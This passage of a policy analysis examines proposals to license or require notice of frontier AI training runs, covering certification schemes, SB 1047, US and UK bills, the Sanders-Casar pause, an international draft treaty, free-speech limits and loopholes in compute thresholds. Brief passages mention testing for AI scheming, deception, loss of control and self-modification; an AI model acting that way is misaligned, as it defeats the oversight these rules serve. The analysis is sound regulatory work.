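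The shortage of past cases matters much less when officials only have to decide whether a filing is complete. An engineer can see that a monitoring plan leaves out a whole category of tools without having read many other plans. Officials would need more experience to judge the danger of the model, and they would get it faster by asking for data on every flagship run from the beginning, including those they expected to allow. If they asked for data on only 2.1 per cent of filings, as the merger agencies do, they would make a request about once every 19 months at 30 filings a year, far too rarely to learn from.

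## How would licensing before training work, and what became of the proposals?

Under a licence to train, a developer may not start a covered run until an official approves it. If the agency is slow, the run has to wait, as a new chemical does at the EPA. Neither the United States nor the EU requires such a licence, though researchers have described in some detail how one could work. Legislators have considered the idea several times since 2023, but most settled on rules that apply after training.

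### A licence modelled on aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify a new type of aircraft. Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration, perhaps inside the Department of Energy. A developer would first discuss its next model informally with the agency, then report how much compute it planned to use. If the total, including fine-tuning, was above 10^26 operations, the developer would need a Training Authorization before it could begin training. The agency could also choose to review a run slightly below the threshold, or a smaller one with an unfamiliar design.

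For most projects of this size, the agency would appoint a Board of its own senior inspectors, independent machine learning experts and any consultants the Board asked for. The Board would decide how closely to examine the project based on the developer's experience, the novelty of the design and the planned release date. It would remain assigned to the project until the decision on release, and could reject the developer's documents at each stage.

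The developer's application would have to contain:

- a full description of the model's architecture and training data, and of where the company plans to deploy it
- a timetable showing the operations planned for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning
- forecasts of how well the model will score on tests at various checkpoints, with a range for each score and the evidence behind it
- safety measures that will be working when training starts, with a margin in case the model turns out more capable than expected
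- the data centres it will use, with enough security for a model of the expected capability

The agency would use the forecasts to decide how strict the safety and security measures must be. Say a developer forecasts that its model will solve 20 to 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training, and 40 to 50 per cent at the end. If the halfway checkpoint solves 27 per cent, training continues. If it solves 45 per cent, the developer must revise its later forecasts and may have to improve its security. Salvador expects this to encourage accurate forecasts, because a company that forecasts too high pays for precautions it doesn't need, and one that forecasts too low risks a pause.

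But developers are still bad at forecasting individual abilities. Salvador would allow wide ranges for unusual models, and a forecast of 10 to 70 per cent would rarely be wrong and so would rarely trigger a review. The Board would probably have to base most of its first decision on the safety measures and the data centres, which its inspectors can examine.

If the Board is satisfied, the agency issues an authorization that specifies the model's details, the timetable, the compute for each phase, the approved data centres and the required precautions. The developer then notifies the agency and starts training.

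### Approval after the run has started

The agency would keep inspecting the developer during training to check that the run matched the authorization and that the precautions were in place. The Board could order a pause if new forecasts showed that the run would produce a model it probably would not have authorized. Salvador gives the example of a model that is already as good as any in the world after only a third of its training.

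During training, the agency would draw up a list of requirements for release, called the Certification Basis, and the developer would plan tests to show that the model met each one. This saves time, since training takes months anyway. When training ended, the developer would run the tests and the agency would check the results. If the model passed, the developer would get a document stating where and how it could deploy the model, and would have continuing safety duties after that.

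The FAA's requirements are precise. A twin-engined airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent at a certain point after take-off, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes. The FAA adds special conditions for new features, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Nobody can yet write an equivalent list for an AI model. Salvador wants requirements that are specific and testable but together cover every serious risk, and accepts that a very specific list may omit something important. The first versions might therefore have to rely more on general principles.

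If the agency will decide on release anyway, it needs a separate reason to control training. Salvador's main reasons are that someone could steal an unfinished model, or that the company could use it internally before approval. *Certified Safe* suggests that a government might start with approval before sale and add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 gave a stronger reason. It happened during a test and involved a model that was never meant for release, so approval before sale would have come too late or not at all.

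### Reaching approval in steps

Belfield would start with duties like those in the 2023 US order and make them stricter as models became more capable and dangerous. He sets no dates for this.

Developers would first give notice of each planned frontier run. Until recently, he points out, governments learned about new models when companies announced them or chose to mention them earlier. With notice, officials would at least know which runs to ask about.

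Next, a developer would have to assess the risks of the run before starting it and submit a safety case describing the abilities and dangers it expected, its information security, and its plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on the case, or licensed auditors could carry out the assessment. Belfield wants the assessment done early because someone could steal the model before anyone knew what it could do.

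In the last step, regulators would approve particular runs. If they were not convinced that the risks were low enough, the run should not happen. Uncertainty would therefore count against the developer, whereas under the earlier steps a developer with an unconvincing safety case could still go ahead.

The duties on security and release would develop in parallel. At first, companies would only have to describe their protections, but they might later have to meet fixed standards. Belfield cites five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and writes that in 2024 no company reached the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Regulators might eventually have to approve the release of high-risk models too.

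Belfield also suggests that a government could enforce the system by letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. This would work well against a newcomer, which could not start an unauthorized run without the chips. It would be much weaker against OpenAI or xAI, which already have access to more than 100,000 each, unless the government also controlled the supply of replacement chips.

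### California's SB 1047

California came closer than any other American state to controlling the start of a training run. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed a weaker version in August.

| | As introduced | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, and some large modifications of such models |
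| Main duties before training | Certify that the model will not have hazardous capabilities; otherwise prepare security, a means of full shutdown and a safety protocol | Prepare security, a means of full shutdown and a safety protocol |
| Who receives the documents | A new state office, the Frontier Model Division | The Attorney General, who gets a redacted protocol and can ask for the full one |
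| Ban where an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Covers starting the training | Covers use and release, but not use for training or testing |

Developers did not need the state's approval under either version, so neither was a licence. The first version was closer to self-licensing. A developer that wanted to avoid the stricter duties had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. Forecasts of a model's capabilities are poor, so an honest developer would have found it hard to certify this for any model much larger than existing ones.

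The first version would also have given the state advance notice, since it would have received either a certificate or a safety protocol. AI companies lobbied hard against the bill. Anthropic, for example, objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. In August, the legislature dropped the new office and the threat of perjury. The Attorney General would still have received a protocol before a developer's first covered run, but the protocol did not have to include the run's date.

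Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. He thought any rules should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

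Newsom's point about small models is correct, but it is a reason to add rules for them. The setting in which a company will use a model is also often unknown before training. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so he had evidently come to accept size as a trigger for regulation. The law kept the transparency requirements but left out the duty to prepare a shutdown mechanism before training.

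### From licensing to testing in Congress

In 2023, Sam Altman told the Senate that OpenAI favoured licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment, and the head of RAND also asked for a licensing regime, according to *Certified Safe*. That September, senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for a law. Under it, an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The senators did not specify whether a company would need the licence before it trained a model or only before it sold one.

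In their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, they chose to act later. The Energy Department would run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers could not deploy such a model without taking part. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, the aim is to base future regulation on the test results. The programme would look for signs of incidents such as loss of control or scheming, where a model deceives people to pursue its own ends. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it.

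A company that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day, according to *S. 2938*, a page on the tracking site Legisletter. The page lists no action on the bill since 29 September 2025, when the senators introduced it and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. A wider proposal from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also includes an evaluation programme in the same department. Officials would learn more from these tests than from a forecast, but the company could finish training before the tests took place.

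### Labour's plan in Britain

In February 2024, when Britain's Labour Party was in opposition, its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, told the BBC that Labour would legally require companies to tell the government if they planned to develop AI systems above a certain level of capability. Companies would also have to test the systems under independent oversight. The plan did not require a licence, and its capability threshold would have been hard to apply to a model that did not exist yet.

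The plan faded after that. Labour's election manifesto in June promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but did not mention notice of planned systems. After Labour won the election in July, that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme, said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation, and listed no AI bill. Ministers then repeatedly postponed the legislation and had still not introduced it more than two years after the election.

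### The Sanders-Casar pause

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Three weeks earlier, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* had announced it as a way to make companies keep their promises, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said at some point that they would stop development if it outran their safeguards. Sanders's office released the full text with a section-by-section summary, and Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes both.

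The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, also includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The difference matters because the summary's broader wording could plausibly cover a model that a company already has.

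For training runs, the more immediate measure is a pause on developing advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. GPT-4, released in March 2023, passed that threshold, so the pause would cover much more than the largest runs of 2026.

The pause has no fixed end. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later without a confirmed director. A whole department might take longer to set up, and it would then have to write rules. A president who opposed AI development could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who supported it could fill them quickly and issue lenient rules.

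After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The charter would license the company, but it is less clear whether each training run would need separate permission. That would depend on whether the department's rules let it reject a plan or only receive it.

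The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction or to modify their own functions. In a statement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would also stop AI from developing new AI in place of humans. Nobody can test for these abilities before a model exists, so a developer could follow its approved plan and still end up with a banned system. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

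Employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that he preferred a more measured approach. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it expires in January, and President Trump could veto it if Congress passes it.

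### Permission across borders

A national licence does not bind a company that trains its model in another country. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants to prevent superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would give part of the decision to an international body. The United States and China would lead it, and each member would have to enforce these limits on its own territory:

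| Compute used for training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No report needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | The member country reports the run in advance, and an international secretariat may refuse it |
| Above 10^24 operations in total, or 10^23 in post-training | Prohibited |

For a run in the middle band, the secretariat would receive the training code and an estimate of the compute. It could ask for checkpoints and order a pause if they showed worrying abilities. The run could begin if the secretariat did not respond within 30 days, but the secretariat could extend that period. An American official could no longer approve a run that the secretariat had refused.

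These limits are extremely low. The university group in Abu Dhabi used about 2.1 × 10^24 operations to pretrain its largest K2-Horizon model, so that project would have been illegal. A low ceiling makes some sense if algorithms keep improving, because a small run may later achieve what only a huge one can today. But it would also create a lot of work for the secretariat. At the earlier price of $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^22 operations costs about $14,000 and one of 10^24 about $1.4 million. Thousands of companies and universities could afford a run in that range. The secretariat would probably let most runs through by default, or extend the wait so often that it worked like a licence requirement.

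Belfield would leave licensing decisions with national regulators. An International AI Agency would check that each country's regulation met a common standard, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. He bases this on the nuclear system, in which inspectors check that countries use nuclear material peacefully and supplier countries restrict exports. Chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods, because one to three companies dominate many steps of the chip supply chain, while each controlled nuclear good has six to 59 manufacturers. The threat of losing chip imports is weaker against a country that can make good chips itself, which China is trying to do.

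MIRI's proposal acknowledges that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement. In September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek agreements banning superintelligence, but the American pause would not depend on reaching one.

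### Free speech and other constitutional limits

American courts are very suspicious of laws that require people to get permission before they speak. A developer could argue that code is speech, that training a model is a way of writing code, and that requiring a licence to train is therefore censorship. This argument has some precedent. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, so it is not binding, but another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

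The reply is that a training licence would regulate what a machine does rather than what anyone says. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A licence that dealt only with containment, monitoring and protection against theft would fit that reasoning well. No court has decided whether training a model is speech.

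The licence would be harder to defend if officials also judged a model's opinions. *Certified Safe* includes bias and misinformation among the possible requirements for release, and a court might see those as rules about content. It would be safer to leave them out of the decision on training. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. If a court treated training as speech, a licence with a 30-day deadline would have a much better chance of being upheld than a pause with no end date.

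Other constitutional limits would affect the details of licensing more than whether it is allowed. A model's design is a trade secret, and therefore a kind of property, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may require a company to submit such data as a condition of approval if the company knows in advance how officials will use it. Inspectors might need warrants to enter data centres. Opponents of a state licence could argue that one state was regulating the whole country's commerce. A federal statute would avoid that problem and give the agency the clear authority from Congress that Biden's order lacked.

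### An advantage for the biggest companies

Large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams, so a licence may protect them from competition. Salvador accepts that the process could be too burdensome for small or new firms, and mentions subsidies as a remedy. A pause could help the leading companies even more if their existing products stayed on sale while nobody could train a rival.

Belfield answers that small firms do not compete at the frontier anyway. In 2024 he expected frontier runs to cost billions of dollars before long, which no start-up or academic group could raise, and compliance to cost a small fraction of that. His answer works for a threshold of 10^26 operations, where the computing alone costs about $140 million at $2 an hour, but not for the Sanders-Casar threshold of 10^25. A run of that size costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise, and a few months of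 paperwork could use up much of their money. A threshold that rose with the largest runs would protect start-ups better than a subsidy.

### Whether an agency could do the job

Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative opinion column on the Sanders-Casar plan, cites the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak as reasons to doubt that Washington could supervise AI. The column concedes that these comparisons don't prove the point, but says AI would be harder to oversee than a railway. Its more serious objection is that a cabinet department with power over every advanced model would become political.

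Salvador offers the FAA as a better comparison. When *Certified Safe* came out in 2024, American commercial aviation had recorded two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. But that figure leaves out crashes abroad. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing, and one crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and another in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people in total. An AI agency would be even more tempted to rely on developers for expertise, since most people who understand frontier training work for them.

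Independent experts on the Board would help with both problems, especially if they could publish their reasons for disagreeing with the agency. Politics is also a danger without a licence, as the informal delay of GPT-5.6 showed. A licence with written criteria would give a president fewer chances to favour a friend, but the licensing power would be permanent.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

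Applications under *Certified Safe* would describe the architecture and training data of every leading American model. A spy who got into the agency could steal all the companies' plans without attacking each company separately.

Salvador would let developers mark information as proprietary, and argues that the FAA receives valuable aircraft designs that are not regularly stolen. But foreign governments do want this kind of material. In 2021 an American jury convicted a Chinese intelligence officer of trying to steal engine technology from GE Aviation. He targeted the company, not the regulator, and AI companies' own security may be the greater weakness if it is still below RAND's third level. A licence that made them improve their security could prevent more theft than it caused.

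The agency could also store fewer of the developer's secrets. Its inspectors could read the sensitive parts on the developer's premises, with a record of who saw what, and keep only their conclusions. MIRI's draft takes a similar approach, with supervised access to data and protection against copying.

### Losing ground to foreign rivals

Trump describes AI as a race with China that the United States must win. If American companies have to wait for permission and Chinese companies do not, the American lead will shrink.

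The longer developers have to wait, the more of its lead a country loses. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. A rival that kept up this pace would increase its compute by 26 to 30 per cent during a 60-day delay, and four- to fivefold during a year's pause. A country with a clear lead can tolerate the shorter delay, and a developer can avoid most of it by applying while it builds the cluster. The country would also lose its lead if someone stole the model, which the security conditions in a licence are supposed to prevent.

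None of this does much to solve the problems of a long pause by one country. Casar acknowledged to Roll Call that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies set their own limits, based on their tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair argument for regulation, but it does not address what would happen if China kept training. The bill's export controls might slow China down, and its diplomacy might eventually produce a treaty, but the pause would begin before either had time to work.

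## How could a developer avoid triggering the duty?

A developer has to give notice or apply for a licence only if its training run fits the definition in the law. Sometimes it can stay outside that definition by organising the work differently, without hiding anything. Better drafting of the law can close most of these gaps, but preventing developers from concealing runs that the law plainly covers depends on detection.

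This section compares the EU's definition with those in the rule that BIS proposed in 2024 and in the FRONTIER Act. The BIS rule never took effect, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill and has no notice requirement, but a future American law could easily borrow from either.

| | BIS proposal | EU rule | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to exceed the threshold | A single training run, above 10^26 | All computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, above 10^25 | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, above 10^26 |
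| Type of operation | Integer or floating-point | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Future training | Runs planned within six months | Training that the developer can foresee | No mention of plans |
| Changing the threshold | Up or down | Up or down | Up only |

### One project in two stages

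Suppose a developer plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations on a cluster at the 2023 reporting threshold, running at 40 per cent of its top speed. It divides the work into two stages of 6 × 10^25, each lasting about 17 days. The first stage runs from 1 to 18 March. The developer saves the model, spends a few weeks preparing new data, and continues training the same model from 1 to 18 May.

| Rule | What it measures | Result |
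|---|---|---|
| Per run (BIS proposal) | 6 × 10^25, twice | The developer reports neither stage |
| Cumulative (FRONTIER Act) | 1.2 × 10^26 | The model passes the threshold on 12 May, six days before training ends |
| Cumulative, including intended computing (California's SB 53) | 1.2 × 10^26 | The law covers the developer from 1 March if it planned both stages at the start |

Splitting the project would make no difference in the EU, where the first stage alone is six times the threshold.

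BIS could have argued that the two stages were one run, because the definition in the Federal Register is loose enough to cover a single plan carried out in two parts. But the definition also fits each stage by itself. It counts fine-tuning as training but doesn't specify whether the operations used in fine-tuning should be added to those used in pretraining. A developer with an ordinary reason for the pause, such as waiting for data, would have had a good case for not reporting.

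The FRONTIER Act's cumulative count mostly solves this, but a flaw in the House of Representatives text could exclude the second stage. That stage is more pretraining, so it is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning in the usual sense. It would have to count as an "other substantial modification", and the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights. The sponsors probably wrote that definition with the bill's reporting duties in mind. The copy of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database, uses "other material modifications", which fits a second stage of pretraining much better.

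A safer definition would count every operation used to set or change the model's parameters, including those used to train any earlier model whose parameters it reuses. It should also count computing the developer intends to use, as SB 53 does.

Congress could also add a general rule against avoidance. Under the American merger rules, officials disregard any device companies use to avoid filing and look at the substance of the deal. Officials applying such a rule to a split training run would have to prove why the developer split it. A cumulative count doesn't depend on the developer's motive, so the general rule would work better as a backup to the count.

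### What goes into the total

The 2023 US order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards the threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They chose that figure because they found that performance improved by about 2 per cent, a statistically significant gain, once fine-tuning reached 14.4 per cent.

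The 15 per cent minimum saves developers from adding up every small adjustment, but it leaves a gap. A model pretrained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 14 per cent has used about 1.08 × 10^26 in total, yet the rule would count only the pretraining. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites estimates that post-training already took 10 to 20 per cent of a model's training compute. Because that share is so large, it is better to count all post-training compute, as the FRONTIER Act does.

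Synthetic data needs its own rule. When a developer uses one model to write training text for another, the computing happens outside the new model's training run, perhaps months earlier, so the FRONTIER Act's phrase "computing for the original training run" would not naturally include it. Congress could copy the EU's rule and limit the exception for public data to text that someone else published.

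Distillation leaves a wider gap. A small "student" model can gain much of the ability of the larger "teacher" it learns from while using far fewer operations. If the teacher crossed the threshold, officials should already know about it, but they may not hear about the student. If both stayed below the threshold, officials may not hear about either.

When a developer distils a model, the Commission lets it leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. However, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal blog post from Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the EU guidelines as counting the original model's compute when a developer distils or quantises it, at least in deciding whether the smaller version is general-purpose. That makes sense for quantising, which only stores the same parameters less precisely, but for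 distillation it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's list of exclusions.

A 2025 version of New York's RAISE bill, on the New York State Senate website, addressed distillation with a simple rule that a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model. The rule would also have covered very small distilled models that pose little danger. The legislature has since redrafted the act, so this clause is not a guide to current law.

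Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adjusting the count of operations instead, because reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. With the full adjustment, a student trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.5 × 10^26. But they accept that the estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings, so a court might find a factor of ten arbitrary. The New York wording with a minimum size for the student would be easier to defend.

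Read literally, the EU threshold leaves out operations on integers (whole numbers) because it counts floating-point operations. The American texts include both. But the FRONTIER Act's definition lacks BIS's rule that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, a gap that one more sentence in the bill would close. Without that rule, a developer that counted the pair as one would report 6 × 10^25 operations for a run of 1.2 × 10^26.

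Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether repeated work counts twice when a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, and whether computing counts if the developer spent it on a new technique that didn't help. They also ask how to treat a model that keeps learning while customers use it. If the law counted all the computing used to run such a model, almost any popular product would eventually cross the threshold. Counting only the operations that update the model's parameters would avoid that.

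They accept that each question can be answered, but they expect states to answer differently. The same model could then be covered in one state and exempt in another.

### Whose computing counts

The BIS proposal applied to organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company, usually formed under the law of the country where it operates, so an American developer could have avoided the reporting duty by having such a subsidiary carry out a large run. BIS might still have argued that the parent was really conducting the run.

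The rule also missed a foreign company training a model in Texas, because such a company is not formed under American law and the words about persons located in the United States covered only individuals. A better rule would apply to any large run on American soil, and to any run by a company that an American company controls.

It is also unclear who has the duty when a developer hires another firm to train its model. BIS placed the duty on whoever was "conducting" the run, and each company might say that the other was doing so. The EU's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed for it, and an American rule could do the same.

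The FRONTIER Act adds together the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates to decide whether its heavier duties apply. But it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is linked to it through one in either of two other ways. A parent that owns its AI lab directly has no intermediary, so it may not count as an affiliate. Suppose the lab has spent $8 billion on AI over three years and its parent has spent $4 billion. Their combined spending passes the $10 billion test for a "very large" developer, which must hire a licensed auditor, but the lab's spending alone falls below it.

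A court might decide that Congress meant to include direct control, but the definition in a bill on the Illinois General Assembly website would be safer because it covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries".

A company can also start from a model that somebody else trained, since a per-run rule counts only the company's own additional training. The FRONTIER Act includes the original run when a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model", and does not require that model to be the developer's own. Under the Act, a company that buys a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would have a frontier model. The company might not know the original figure, so the law should require the seller to disclose it.

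The EU's one-third test for modified models, set out in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, is more lenient. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, another company could modify it using almost 10^26 more, nearly ten times the EU threshold, and normally not have to notify the Commission. The law firm Steptoe describes the test as indicative, so the Commission may have some room to depart from it.

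California's vetoed SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. A fixed threshold works better when the original model is very large, because the amount of exempt compute doesn't grow with the model.

### When a plan becomes a duty

Advance notice depends on what a company intends to do, and a company can put off deciding. Suppose a developer starts a run of 8 × 10^25 operations in March and will decide in April whether to extend it to 1.2 × 10^26. In March it can truthfully say that it has no plan to cross the American threshold. It might have left the decision until April for good reasons, or to avoid reporting.

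The reporting duty mentioned only what a company "plans", so a company could rely on the lack of a formal decision. BIS could have prevented this by also applying the duty when a company had "knowledge" that a run would cross the threshold. Its text already defined "knowledge" by reference to the export control rules, where the word includes being aware that something will very probably happen. Those rules also let officials infer knowledge when a person has deliberately avoided the facts.

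The EU's "becomes known" trigger is harder to avoid if it covers whatever a provider can reasonably foresee, but that reading appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. An American statute could put the foreseeability test in its text. Courts could then use records such as budgets and chip reservations to decide what the company should have foreseen.

Another remedy is to allow for uncertainty in the estimate. If a rule accepted estimates within 30 per cent, as the EU does, it could require notice whenever the estimate plus 30 per cent exceeded the threshold. For a threshold of 10^26, a developer would have to file once its estimate passed about 7.7 × 10^25, so the developer in the example would have to report in March. Alternatively, the developer could declare a maximum and promise to file before exceeding it. Officials can check a declared maximum against the finished run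 more easily than they can investigate what managers intended.

### Deliberate avoidance and ordinary progress

Nobody has publicly documented a case of a developer splitting or moving a training run to avoid a reporting threshold. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the American survey answers are secret and the Commission has not published the notices it received. Developers also had little to gain from avoiding the threshold, since reporting a run did not put it at risk. A licence requirement or a 60-day wait would give them a much stronger reason to look for ways around the rule.

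Pistillo and Villalobos quote a warning from the legal scholar Sandra Wachter that a threshold encourages providers to optimise their models to stay below it without necessarily making them safer. The easiest way is to train a little less, which is legal under any fixed threshold. If b in the scaling law is 0.05, cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 increases the part of the loss that training can remove by only about 0.9 per cent. The government would then receive no notice of a model almost as capable as one the developer would have had to report. Officials could partly correct for this if they had the power Salvador proposes to review runs slightly below the threshold.

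Better algorithms cause a bigger problem, even when no developer is trying to avoid the duty. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months later. They think the mini models are unlikely to have crossed 10^26 operations.

Suppose the computing needed for a particular dangerous ability falls by two-thirds each year. If it takes 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026, it will take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would cover the first developer to build such a model but miss later developers, who may be less careful. The same threshold would also cover a growing number of ordinary models as the largest runs grow.

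The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise its thresholds but not lower them, so the Under Secretary could respond only to growth in the largest runs. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the thresholds, but covering a dangerous model trained with less compute may require a lower compute threshold, which only Congress could provide. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

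The restriction protects developers from a regulator that keeps extending its own powers. Congress could keep most of that protection and still let the Under Secretary lower the threshold, but only after a written finding about a specific danger and never below a fixed minimum.

The EU has more flexibility because the Commission can amend its threshold itself. SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes. The Commission can also classify models that fall below the threshold, including after an alert from a scientific panel, but this power is little help with advance notice because the Commission would usually need evidence about a model that already exists.

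The Center for Data Innovation wants a federal definition based on capabilities, which officials would update as models change. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 had a similar test. It covered a model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. This standard adjusts automatically as algorithms improve. Developers would have to forecast performance before training, but average performance is easier to forecast than any single dangerous ability. Combining this standard with a fixed compute threshold would cover efficient models without letting a developer escape the duty by forecasting a poor result.

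A count of training operations leaves out the computing a model uses after training. Reasoning models often perform better when given more computing for a question, and a group of small models can divide a hard task. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators consider this later computing too. But a developer can't know before training how much computing its customers will use, so rules on release and internal use are a better place to address it.

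Caputo (2025) warns more broadly that officials can follow AI progress through large pretraining runs only while those runs drive it. He saw growing evidence that this period was ending. Companies were still building much larger clusters in 2026, so pretraining still matters.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these definitions by making the company the trigger. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. In their sample wording, the law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

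The case for basing the duty on a company's spending is partly practical. The leading companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods. A high spending threshold also spares start-ups and lets officials concentrate on a few companies. Nobody has to decide whether a modified model counts as new, or whether two stages of training count as one run.

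They also argue that some dangers don't come from any particular model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a better training method. Rules that apply to the whole company can address both dangers. Banks are regulated partly in this way, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous.

A company could try to avoid triggering the duty by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in other fields. Banking regulators look for common control, for example, and labour law can treat closely connected businesses as a single employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think an attempt would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

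*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that company-level thresholds may bring in huge firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. The sample wording counts only spending on advanced general-purpose models, which should exclude most of these firms.

A capable company that spends less is a harder problem. At the earlier rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. A company could buy the computing for seven such runs in a year for just under $1 billion, not counting staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous models behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer to that.

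The FRONTIER Act has a further gap because it counts a developer as "large" only if it meets a revenue test as well as a spending test. A start-up that had spent $5 billion on AI but earned less than $50 million over three years would not count as large, however powerful its model, so it would not have to register or publish a safety framework. Congress should drop the revenue test for this purpose.

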